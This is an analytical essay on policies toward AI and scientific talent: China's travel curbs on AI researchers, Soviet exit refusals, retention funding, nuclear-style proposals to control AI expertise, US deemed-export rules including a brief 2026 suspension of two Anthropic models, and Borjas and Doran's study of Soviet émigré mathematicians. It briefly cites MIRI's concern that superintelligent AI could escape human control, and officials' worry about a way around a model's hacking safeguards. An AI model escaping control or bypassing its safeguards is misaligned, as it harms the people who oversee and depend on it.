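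A fuller version of the argument for exit controls starts from tacit knowledge. A company cannot secure what an engineer has learned from years of training large models the way it secures its files, and no court can order that knowledge back once a foreign rival hires the engineer. If only a few hundred people have it, a government can protect it by restricting them and leaving everyone else free to travel. The Cyberspace Administration of China has assured ordinary travellers that the new regulation is not aimed at them, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

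A few departures can also do great damage, and China itself gained from the departure of Moonshot AI's founder. Yen, who opposes copying China's controls, acknowledges that Western governments have restrictions too, regulating exports and scrutinising the movements of people with security clearances. But a private-sector AI researcher in a Western country can normally leave for a better job, however advanced their work.

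### Objections to exit controls

The most immediate objection to China's travel curbs is that nobody can be sure what they forbid. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that the security and criminal activities in the rules "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). He expects outsiders to learn what the rules mean only when the authorities start to apply them. The campaign group Human Rights in China points out that embassies and provincial governments can judge a citizen's conduct abroad (HRIC, 2026). Officials also have an incentive to refuse travel, because they may be blamed for a leak if they let a researcher go but are unlikely to be blamed for blocking a harmless trip.

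Vague rules have some use for the state, since people who do not know exactly what is forbidden will avoid anything close to it. But AI researchers may then also avoid harmless conversations with foreign colleagues, which bring knowledge into China as well as out of it. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks that restrictions on skilled workers will do more damage than China's controls on money. She gave the example of a process engineer who cannot board a plane, or who refuses a foreign posting for fear of an indefinite ban. Soviet science suffered from an extreme form of this isolation. Chinese AI researchers can read foreign papers and publish abroad, so they are much less cut off and should lose less from making fewer trips.

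Exit controls may also encourage people to leave sooner. The reported restrictions apply to researchers who are already important, while students and junior engineers can usually still leave. Young researchers who want an international career therefore have a reason to go before they become important enough to need permission. Bloomberg's September report raised this possibility, according to 黃. Chinese researchers already abroad may also hesitate to take a job at home if they might not be able to leave again. China would then get fewer of the kind of returnees who have founded its AI companies.

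This prediction is untested because the regulation is too new. If it is right, more Chinese graduates should start their careers abroad over the next few years and fewer should return, though better jobs in China could hide the effect by drawing people home. Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, made the general point that for keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks".

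### Soviet exit refusals

The Soviet Union required every citizen who wanted to emigrate to get an exit visa. The authorities often refused on the ground that the applicant knew state secrets, and people they turned down became known as refuseniks. Scientists were especially likely to be refused because so much Soviet research was military.

Alexander Lerner was one of the most senior. He worked on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. In 1963 he and Vladimir Vapnik published a method for teaching computers to recognise patterns, an early contribution to machine learning. In 1971 Lerner applied to move to Israel. He lost his post, and the authorities refused him a visa because of the secrets he supposedly knew. He held an unofficial seminar in his flat for other scientists in the same position, and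 left in 1988, aged 74.

If the Soviet Union refused to let Lerner leave in order to keep his knowledge from other countries, the refusal worked for more than sixteen years. But because it treated a request to leave as disloyalty, it also lost most of the research he could have done at home in that time.

Under China's reported system, by contrast, AI staff who need approval keep their jobs, their pay and their access to powerful computers, and they usually apply to take a trip, not to emigrate. The system therefore probably wastes much less talent. But both systems rely on a secrecy argument that is difficult for an applicant to dispute and has no natural end. A Soviet scientist could not prove that he had forgotten a secret, and a Chinese engineer barred over technology has no fixed date when the ban must end.

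In August 1972 the Soviet government also began charging emigrants for their higher education. The fee could equal several years' salary. The government stopped collecting it the following year, under pressure from the US Congress.

### Programmes that pay researchers to stay

Yen wants open societies to compete by offering more public research money, better resources and fewer bureaucratic obstacles. He gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for China in 2020. Beijing gave Zhu a lavishly funded institute, while in the United States his ideas were out of fashion and his background had come under suspicion. More American money might have kept him, but it would have addressed only some of his reasons for leaving.

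Yen also suggests milder restrictions. He thinks that where the public has paid to train a researcher, it could reasonably ask for a cooling-off period before certain jobs, or for repayment if the researcher leaves. Repayment somewhat resembles the Soviet education charge, but researchers would agree to the terms before taking the money, whereas the Soviet Union imposed its charge on people who already had their degrees.

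Canada has one of the oldest national AI programmes. In 2017 it committed C$125 million to a strategy that included research chairs at institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The chairs give researchers several years of dependable funding, and the government said it wanted to attract and retain them. In 2024 it promised another C$2 billion, mainly for the chips and data centres that AI research needs.

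The United States has put more emphasis on access to compute. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers computing time, data and models, some donated by technology companies. Its main purpose is to widen access, but it also weakens one reason researchers leave universities, which is that only large companies can afford the chips they need. An academic who joins a company in the same country is lost to the university but not to the country, so a programme can keep researchers in universities without affecting how many emigrate.

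Governments cannot match what companies pay the best-known researchers. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Public money probably influences students, professors and junior researchers more than it influences the best-known researchers.

Employers can also use non-compete clauses, which stop a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time. California, where many leading AI companies are based, generally does not enforce them. Britain does if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff in London from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. China allows them for up to two years and requires the employer to pay compensation. These clauses protect the company rather than the country, because they cover domestic rivals as well as foreign ones.

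Restrictions on leaving may even drive people away. Marx, Singh and Fleming studied this in a 2015 article on non-competes and brain drain, using a change of law in Michigan as a natural experiment. In 1985 the state began to allow non-competes, apparently by accident. Inventors then became more likely to move to states that did not enforce them, and the effect was strongest among those whose work had the most impact. Moving between American states is much easier than emigrating, so the effect across national borders is probably weaker, but the study is still evidence that restrictions can push out the people a government most wants to keep.

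China's Young Thousand Talents, a large funding programme, brings back early-career scientists in many fields from abroad. Shi, Liu and Wang reported in *Science* in 2023 that the recruits were very good but, as a group, not quite at the top before they returned. After returning, they published more than comparable scientists who had stayed overseas, mainly because they had more money and larger teams. This is encouraging for supporters of funding, but people who have never left may respond differently from those persuaded to return.

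No comparable evaluation seems to exist for the programmes aimed at AI. The Stanford figures for 2025 show that more AI researchers left Canada than moved there, eight years after its strategy began, but it might have lost more without the chairs. A fair test would compare researchers who narrowly won a chair with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group were still in Canada several years later.

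## Treating AI expertise as a proliferation risk

China restricts its AI researchers largely to keep an advantage over its rivals. Another reason to control AI expertise is that it could help someone cause a catastrophe. People who take this view want governments to treat AI expertise more like knowledge of nuclear weapons. A researcher who stays at home can worry them as much as one who leaves, because the dangerous project may be domestic.

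### The argument and its nuclear precedent

The argument depends on four claims: frontier AI can enable mass harm; some of the expertise needed to build it is scarce and held by people; dangerous actors can hire those people; and governments can lower the risk at an acceptable cost by monitoring, restricting or paying those experts.

Supporters disagree about what the harm would be. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and Scale AI founder Wang (2025) worry about terrorists who use AI to design a virus or attack a power grid, as well as about rival states and loss of control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worry most that AI much smarter than people at every mental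 task could escape control and cause human extinction, whoever built it. When Congress passed its first law on nuclear secrets in 1946, Hiroshima had already shown what the weapons could do. AI has caused nothing comparable, so the argument about harm rests on forecasts and on tests of current models.

Whether AI expertise is scarce depends on whom one counts. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the announcements of six leading models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Only a few hundred of these may be critical. One laboratory head said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. At the other extreme, tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Estimates of the number of Soviet weapons experts varied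 for the same reason.

A dangerous actor's ability to use a hired expert depends on compute. A nuclear physicist cannot build a bomb without uranium or plutonium, and Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips can play the same limiting role in AI. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have worked out about half of them with fewer than eight top-end chips. A cluster that small is practically impossible to detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so a group with a few experts and a few chips could make discoveries without being able to build a frontier model.

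Money is a less likely motive than it was in 1992, since frontier AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues are more concerned about pressure and ideology. They describe a researcher at an American company who visits a rival country and cannot leave until he has disclosed confidential ideas. They also mention employees who might release a model because they believe technology should be free to all.

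MIRI regards any company trying to build superintelligence as a dangerous actor, so in its view dangerous actors already employ AI researchers. Its goal differs greatly from that of Western governments, which wanted Soviet weapons designers to stay where they were. MIRI wants researchers to stop the work they now do for legal and respected employers.

Nuclear history is the strongest support for the claim that governments can control dangerous knowledge. Under the 1946 law, information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. The government vets and continuously monitors people who work with such information. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments also tried scientist redirection, paying weapons experts to do civilian research. These precedents show that democracies have accepted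 such measures for a small field that began mostly inside government. They provide much less evidence about the burden of applying them to private companies with hundreds of millions of customers.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that more of the danger can spread without any experts moving. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can modify the model without its developers and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs factories and nuclear material. Controls on researchers therefore cannot make up for poorly protected weights.

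### What the two proposals control

The two proposals treat researchers very differently.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences and tracking, to keep them from terrorists and pariah states | Tracking from the factory onwards, with inspectors at large sites |
| Training | No general ban | Ban above a set amount of computing |
| Research | Better protection of secrets | Ban on, or monitoring of, work that leads towards superintelligence |
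| Researchers | Vetting and programmes against insider threats | Interviews, checks on employment, resident auditors and penalties |
| Researchers who lose their work | No provision in the nonproliferation chapter | Incentives suggested in the commentary but not required |

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly want to control objects and information. They would let companies vet job applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows, and have governments share information about employees fired as serious security risks. They propose no limits on where researchers may live or travel, and they include a section on making immigration easier for AI scientists. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure Soviet weapons, as a model for safeguarding chips, not for supporting scientists. Because they would let most AI research continue, they have less need of a plan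 for unemployed researchers.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Article VIII would also restrict research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. The rest would continue under supervision.

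Article IX would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track where they were employed. The researcher's own government would observe each interview to prevent misconduct. Each country would also set penalties. Researchers could still move abroad or change jobs, but not to do prohibited work.

The commentary on Article IX acknowledges that the agreement may leave experts unemployed. It cites the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work, as evidence that incentives could complement penalties. But neither article obliges anyone to pay displaced researchers or find them jobs. Many of these researchers could move to AI work that the draft encourages, such as drug discovery. Without a budget for that transition, the agreement could recreate the problem that Western governments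 faced in 1992.

Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying such a ban. Some are mild, such as protected channels for whistleblowers, perhaps with rewards and asylum for their families. Others would change researchers' lives considerably, such as monitoring software on work devices, secure offices where personal phones are forbidden, lie-detector tests, and sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mostly because people and companies tend to obey the law. He calls the figure speculative.

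### Deemed exports

American export law already restricts what some researchers may learn. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, called a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents, so a Chinese engineer with a green card can see material that a colleague on an H-1B visa cannot. It also does not cover published information. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) warns technology employers that routine access at work can require a licence even if nothing leaves the country.

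Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They usually use a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for deciding who may see what. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that when an employee needs controlled material, the company applies for a licence for that person and submits a résumé. Officials use the résumé to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere, and the employee must stay away from the work until they decide. Exceptions exist for citizens of some partner countries but not for Chinese citizens. Under separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

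AI complicates the rule because a model can produce controlled information on request. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon might receive an answer that the law forbids them to see. A company can block certain staff from opening a file, but it cannot always predict what a model will write. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies record employees' prompts to internal models and the outputs.

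In June 2026 the government briefly applied the rule to models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed worried about a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

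Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the order was the first in which the department treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

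On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that four days later the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and that its letter expressly mentioned deemed exports. Two weeks is too short to show whether such orders make foreign researchers leave, but the episode showed how quickly a company's foreign staff could lose access to the models they work on.

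No general rule now requires a licence to show a foreign employee a frontier model. The Biden administration introduced an export-control category for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule that created it. A new regulation formally removed the category on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Deemed-export rules still apply to other controlled technology that AI researchers handle, such as some chip designs, and the government could send another company an order like the one in June. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026).

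### Limits on Americans who work for Chinese chip makers

Deemed-export rules limit what foreigners may learn from Americans. In October 2022 the Commerce Department also barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. The ban applies even when the factory uses no American equipment or technology (Covington, 2022), so an engineer can break it just by giving advice.

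An American engineer may still move to Shanghai under this rule, so it is not an exit control, but it forbids the work that would make the move valuable. It also put many Chinese-born engineers in a difficult position. Gordon (2022) reported in Fortune that hundreds of Chinese-American executives at Chinese technology companies might have to choose between their citizenship and their jobs.

The rule affected people within days. The American equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research withdrew their American staff from China, according to the electronics news site Evertiq, which also mentioned reports of resignations at several Chinese chip companies. In Semiconductor Digest, the market-research firm IDTechEx described a wave of mass withdrawals. These early accounts don't establish how many people left in total or how much Chinese chip production suffered, and some of those who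 left may have been replaceable.

The rule's main weakness is that it binds people through their American status, which those with the strongest reasons to stay in China can give up. Evertiq noted in 2022 that the founder of AMEC, one of China's largest makers of chip equipment, was a US citizen. AMEC's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese. His reasons may have had nothing to do with the rule, but the change illustrates this weakness.

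The limits still appear to be in force, since Morrison Foerster does not list their repeal among the main changes in the November 2026 regulation. The department narrowed them in 2023 by exempting Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. They concern chips, so they do not by themselves stop an American from training models for a Chinese company.

### Objections and replies

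AI skills are mostly civilian, and people can learn them almost anywhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that about 4.8 million students have taken one popular online course in machine learning. Most people with these skills build things like search engines or medical software, and controlling them all as potential weapons designers would be absurd. Supporters reply that they want to control only the few thousand people at the frontier. That answers the objection about numbers, but Scher thinks the methods available to everyone may be only several months behind those that leading companies keep secret. If so, guarding the secrets delays a rival by only months, unless the leading companies also stop advancing. MIRI proposes to stop them, so its plan is more consistent on this point than one that controls researchers while the race continues.

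It is also hard to say which AI knowledge is dangerous. The same training method may improve both a system that diagnoses cancer and one that designs viruses. MIRI's draft restricts research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, and leaves an international office to decide what that means. Researchers could reasonably fear that the definition would change after they had started a project. Scher and colleagues reply that nuclear secrecy has the same problem, and that an American agency makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret. But nuclear officials deal with a much narrower subject. A more promising reply is to define the danger by what a person has access to. It is fairly easy to list the employees who can copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards, and much harder to list everyone whose ideas might contribute to a dangerous system.

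Suspicion can also drive researchers away. In 1950 American officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they suspected him of communism. They kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. The same could happen in AI on a larger scale. Just Security cites a CSET estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would send that talent abroad.

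Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, calls exclusion by nationality strategic self-harm that also speeds up China's efforts to become independent. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when the government denies a scientist a research grant on security grounds, the scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, perhaps from a hostile government. This is a plausible argument, not a measured effect, but the same reasoning was behind paying Soviet weapons scientists.

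Just Security proposes vetting people by their access and behavior. Most employees would get only basic checks. Those who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move model weights would face something close to a government security clearance. The government can also soften new rules for people already in their jobs. One regulation on advanced chip and manufacturing technology exempted certain deemed exports to avoid disrupting work in progress, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

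Graded vetting would be much less damaging than a ban, but it would not treat everyone alike. The warning signs in the military export rules that Just Security takes as a model include regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents in China every year would show both. Companies would also need help with the checks. California law gives job applicants a right to request a copy of some background reports, which is awkward if a report discusses suspected links to foreign intelligence. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon and other agencies to build security partnerships with AI companies, in which the agencies might help with personnel vetting.

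Governments could also abuse monitoring. Scher warns that officials could use some of his 28 methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He and his colleagues argue in the draft agreement that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unlimited power. That argument will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, and it does little to justify monitoring researchers to reduce smaller risks.

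Finally, human experts may not remain important. AI companies are automating their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but might not need to hire anyone. Controls on researchers would still help uncover projects that employed people, since those people could inform on them, but would do nothing about a project with almost no staff.

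## Do arriving researchers add to a country's output or displace its own?

Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States brought new ideas but also competed for jobs and attention, and Borjas and Doran found that the competition had the larger effect. Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers published less, and the country probably produced about as many mathematics papers in the 1990s as it would have without the émigrés. German Jewish chemists who fled to the United States in the 1930s, by contrast, seem to have increased American patenting in their fields. But researchers already working in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive on average in either case.

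### Measuring overlap with Soviet research

Borjas and Doran studied 29,392 mathematicians who had published at least one paper between 1970 and 1989 and worked mainly in the United States. This group is much broader than the faculties of famous universities. Its members published an average of 6.8 papers from 1992 to 2008, but the median was one. The 336 émigrés to the United States averaged 27 papers over the same years, with a median of 21.

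The study compares American mathematicians according to how closely their earlier work resembled Soviet mathematics. The American Mathematical Society assigns every paper to a field, and the study used 63 of these fields. For each mathematician i, Borjas and Doran calculated aᵢⱼ, the share of that person's pre-1990 papers in field j. They also calculated sⱼ, field j's share of all Soviet papers. They then compared each mathematician's shares with the Soviet shares in several ways.

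One index of overlap is the correlation between the two lists:

rᵢ = corr(aᵢⱼ, sⱼ), taken across all fields j

It equals 1 if the American's shares rise and fall exactly in step with the Soviet ones. It is about 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the American concentrated on fields that the Soviets neglected.

Another, the index of similarity, adds up the gaps between the shares:

Dᵢ = 1 − ½ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ − sⱼ|

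It equals 1 if the shares match in every field and 0 if the American worked only in fields where the Soviets published nothing.

Suppose there were only three fields, and Soviet papers were split 60%, 30% and 10% among them. An American whose papers were split 50%, 40% and 10% would have a similarity of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.92. One with a split of 0%, 20% and 80% would have a similarity of 0.3 and a correlation of −0.92. Among real mathematicians, Avner Friedman, known for his work on differential equations, had a similarity of 0.41 and a correlation of 0.63. The graph theorist Frank Harary had a similarity of 0.10 and a correlation of −0.04.

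A third index, which Borjas and Doran call intensity, gives more weight to the fields in which the Soviets wrote the most papers.

They then estimated how each person's output changed after 1992, using this equation:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βXᵢₜ + θ(Tₜ × indexᵢ) + error

Here yᵢₜ is the number of papers that mathematician i published in year t. αᵢ accounts for the person's usual output, δₜ for anything that affected everyone that year, and Xᵢₜ for years of experience, since output changes over a career. Tₜ is 0 before 1992 and 1 from then on. The number of interest, θ, is the difference between the change in output after 1992 for a person with full overlap and the change for a person with none.

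The method works only if the émigrés were spread unevenly across fields, and they were. Their share of papers written in the United States rose from almost nothing to about 12% in the ten fields where the Soviets had been strongest relative to the Americans, but stayed below 4% in the ten where the Americans had been relatively strongest.

### The size of the loss

With the correlation index, θ was −0.133, so full overlap reduced a mathematician's output by about 0.13 papers a year compared with zero overlap. Over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008, that adds up to 2.2 papers (0.13 × 17), about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published.

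This one-third loss applies to someone whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly, though Borjas and Doran present it as the loss of the average American. Even Friedman, who had the highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans, was well short of a perfect match. The only average overlap the article gives is 0.09, for mathematicians who supervised doctoral students. At that overlap, the loss is 0.09 × 2.2 = 0.2 papers in 17 years, or 3%.

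A 3% loss per person can still add up to a large total when the people affected greatly outnumber the newcomers. If the 0.09 figure is typical of all 29,392 Americans, together they lost about 350 papers a year, nearly as many as the 370 or so that the émigrés wrote each year in the 1990s.

The estimated loss of papers depends somewhat on the index. The similarity index also shows a clear loss, but the intensity index gives −0.047 with a standard error of 0.028, which could be due to chance. (An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.) Citations fell clearly on all three indices, by about 20 a year for full overlap on the correlation index. The evidence that exposed mathematicians were cited less is therefore stronger than the evidence that they wrote fewer papers.

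Changes in the popularity of particular fields do not explain the loss. American universities might, for example, have lost interest in differential equations after the Cold War for reasons unrelated to immigration. Borjas and Doran allowed for yearly changes specific to each field, and the estimate barely changed. There is also no sign that the loss faded. It was 0.10 papers a year in data up to 1999, and 0.12 when they compared the years before 1992 with 2000 to 2008.

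### Who lost and who did not

The quarter of Americans with the highest correlation wrote fewer highly cited papers after 1992. Their output of papers among the most-cited 10% of their year fell by about 18% (a coefficient of −0.204 on a logarithmic scale). The article's text gives this figure for the top 5%, but its table shows a coefficient of −0.160 for that group, a fall of about 15%. The estimate for the top 1% was smaller still and not statistically significant, so the data provide little evidence about the very best work.

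Young researchers lost the most. At any given time, full overlap raised the risk that a mathematician would stop publishing by about 50%. Among those in the first ten years of their careers, it roughly tripled the risk. For more experienced mathematicians, the estimated increase was small and could have been due to chance. Tenure probably explains much of this difference, since tenured professors keep their jobs when they face new competition.

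Job changes followed the same pattern. Mathematicians who had first published after 1980 were about ten percentage points more likely to move if their institution later hired an émigré, while older colleagues were no more likely to move than before. Those who left these institutions went to places that published 91% fewer papers. Such a large drop is possible because output falls steeply down the rankings. Mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published more than 8,000 papers between 1984 and 2008, while those at an institution ranked about 200th published about 350.

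The 91% is still weak evidence of harm. Elite institutions hired many of the émigrés, and almost anyone who leaves an elite department moves to a lower-ranked one. The estimate controls for the person's own record but not for the rank of the institution they left. A department might also have refused tenure to a young American for other reasons and then hired an émigré to fill the vacancy. Borjas and Doran acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely to explain the whole result, because the émigrés were usually much more senior than the people who left.

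Highly exposed Americans who never wrote a paper with an émigré produced about 19% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations, while those who coauthored with one showed no change. Collaboration may have protected the coauthors, but émigrés may also have picked partners who would have done well anyway. The coauthors numbered 666, or 2.8% of the Americans whose papers could be checked, though the share was 8% among highly exposed mathematicians at the 25 leading institutions.

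Other research also suggests that a great scientist mainly benefits close collaborators. The article cites work by the economist Fabian Waldinger on the scientists whom the Nazis drove out of German universities. Doctoral students who lost their supervisors did worse afterwards, but colleagues in the same departments did not. It also cites a study by Azoulay, Zivin and Wang, which found that star scientists' coauthors became less productive after the stars died.

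Émigrés also helped their own students, who went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than students with American supervisors. The advantage remained when Borjas and Doran compared students at the same institution. But only about 3% of students had an émigré supervisor. Many more had an American supervisor whose field the Soviets had entered, and those students did worse after 1992.

Borjas and Doran calculated an average gain across all students of 0.03 × 0.23, or about 0.007 papers a year, and a loss of 0.97 × 0.09 × 0.43, or about 0.038, which is five times as large. The 0.43 comes from comparing students of different supervisors. When Borjas and Doran compared earlier and later students of the same supervisor, which is a fairer test, the figure fell to 0.18. That reduces the loss to about 0.016, which is still twice the gain but no longer statistically significant. If the most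 talented students chose émigrés as supervisors, some of the apparent gain came from the students' own ability, and the students left for American supervisors would have been weaker on average.

### The national total

To see what happened to the country as a whole, Borjas and Doran used Americans' records from 1970 to 1991 to predict how much each would publish from 1992 to 1999 if nothing unusual happened. They divided the Americans into three groups by how similar their work was to Soviet research, fitted a separate career path for each group, and compared the predictions with what the groups published.

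| Papers a year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 | 121 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 | 127 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | +353 | 72 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 | 190 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 | – | – |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 | −236 | 190 |

Americans wrote 607 fewer papers a year than predicted, a statistically significant shortfall of about 6%. The émigrés' 371 papers offset most of it. The remaining gap of 236 is not statistically significant, so the country's total output seems to have stayed about the same, with émigrés writing some of the papers that Americans would have written.

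The study gives every author full credit for a joint paper, so a paper that an American wrote with an émigré appears in both rows. A paper by two Americans also counts twice, so the total is larger than the number of separate papers.

In a second exercise, covering 1992 to 2008, Americans published 149 fewer papers a year than predicted and the émigrés added 433, so the total was 284 above the prediction. Neither the American shortfall nor the rise in the total is statistically significant. At face value, Americans lost about 1.6 papers for every émigré paper in the first exercise, but only a third of a paper in the second.

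The second exercise does not show that Americans recovered, because it used a different method as well as a longer period. It estimated the effect of overlap from all the years together and then removed that effect from the prediction. The evidence favours displacement in the 1990s, but the margin of error for the whole period is too wide to rule out either heavy displacement or none.

### Why American mathematics did not grow

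Universities barely expanded their mathematics faculties when good mathematicians suddenly became easier to hire. Doctoral departments had 6,008 full-time faculty members with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, an increase of about 2%. In the 82 highest-rated departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal money for mathematical research at universities also declined slightly during the 1990s, after adjusting for inflation.

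Arthur Jaffe, then chair of Harvard's mathematics department, and Derek Bok, the university's president, looked for new money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American academic life. They asked 54 foundations, and all of them refused.

The number of posts was almost fixed, so experienced émigrés competed for them with people who had just finished their doctorates. The unemployment rate among new American mathematics doctorates reached an unprecedented 12% in 1991, and the American Mathematical Society named highly qualified immigrants as a leading cause. Some young mathematicians took jobs with heavier teaching loads, which left less time for research. Others went to Wall Street, where their work no longer counted in the data. Borjas and Doran think people forced out of research are unlikely to have become more productive elsewhere, since they had originally chosen research. That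 is a reasonable guess about their own prospects, but a mathematician who leaves for industry may still be more useful to other people there.

Journal pages and the attention of leading mathematicians were limited too, and Soviet mathematicians could compete for those without emigrating.

To separate the two kinds of competition, Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis in 26 countries. Among the ten with the most mathematicians, overlap with Soviet research harmed local mathematicians more where émigrés made up a larger share of the profession, and also where locals published in the same journals as foreigners. Together the two factors accounted for about 80% of the differences between these ten countries, but two factors can easily fit ten data points. Across all 26 countries, they accounted for between 17% and 37%, depending on the index.

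Soviet émigrés equalled 12% of Israel's existing mathematicians, compared with 1.5% in the United States, but the estimated harm was smaller in Israel and could have been zero. Israel had only about 1,000 mathematicians, so its estimate is imprecise. The comparison still makes it likely that competition for both jobs and journal space mattered. Refusing visas could have protected American jobs, but it would not have kept Soviet papers out of the journals.

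### Mathematicians who changed fields

Paper counts may be a poor measure of knowledge. One theorem may be worth more than a hundred routine results, and a mathematician who has learned a great deal from a new colleague may publish less while working on something harder. Citations partly address this because they give important papers more weight. In the longer exercise, citations to émigrés' papers more than made up for the American shortfall, but the net gain was smaller than its standard error. No one can count the theorems that displaced young Americans would have proved, or the work that others might have built on them.

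In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2012) instead looked at which fields American mathematicians chose to work in. Americans should have moved into a field if Soviet ideas had made it more fruitful, and out of it if competition had made it harder to succeed there.

A mathematician who changes fields has to learn new techniques and find new collaborators. Let C be the productivity lost in doing so, and let ε be the effect of the Soviet arrivals on a person's productivity in a Soviet-style field. Someone who had chosen such a field before 1992 presumably did better there than elsewhere, so they will leave only if ε < −C, meaning that staying would harm their productivity more than moving would. Likewise, someone outside the field will enter only if ε > C. A large movement in either direction is therefore a sign of a large effect.

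Borjas and Doran classified the ten fields with the most Soviet papers as Soviet-style and all others as American-style. They used each American's first published paper to infer their dissertation subject. Before the collapse, Americans who had started in Soviet-style fields wrote 30% to 35% of their later papers in American-style fields. By 2005 the share had risen to about 50%. Those who had started in American-style fields wrote about 20% of their later papers in Soviet-style fields, and this share fell slightly. After adjusting for experience and other differences, Borjas and Doran estimate that the arrivals made a move away from Soviet-style work about 12 percentage points more likely.

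New mathematicians avoided these fields as well. In 1989 about 33% of new American mathematicians published their first paper in a Soviet-style field, compared with about 22% in 2007. Changing fashions may explain some of the decline, since the share also fell in other countries. But it fell about 5.5 percentage points more in the United States, which had received more émigrés relative to its existing output.

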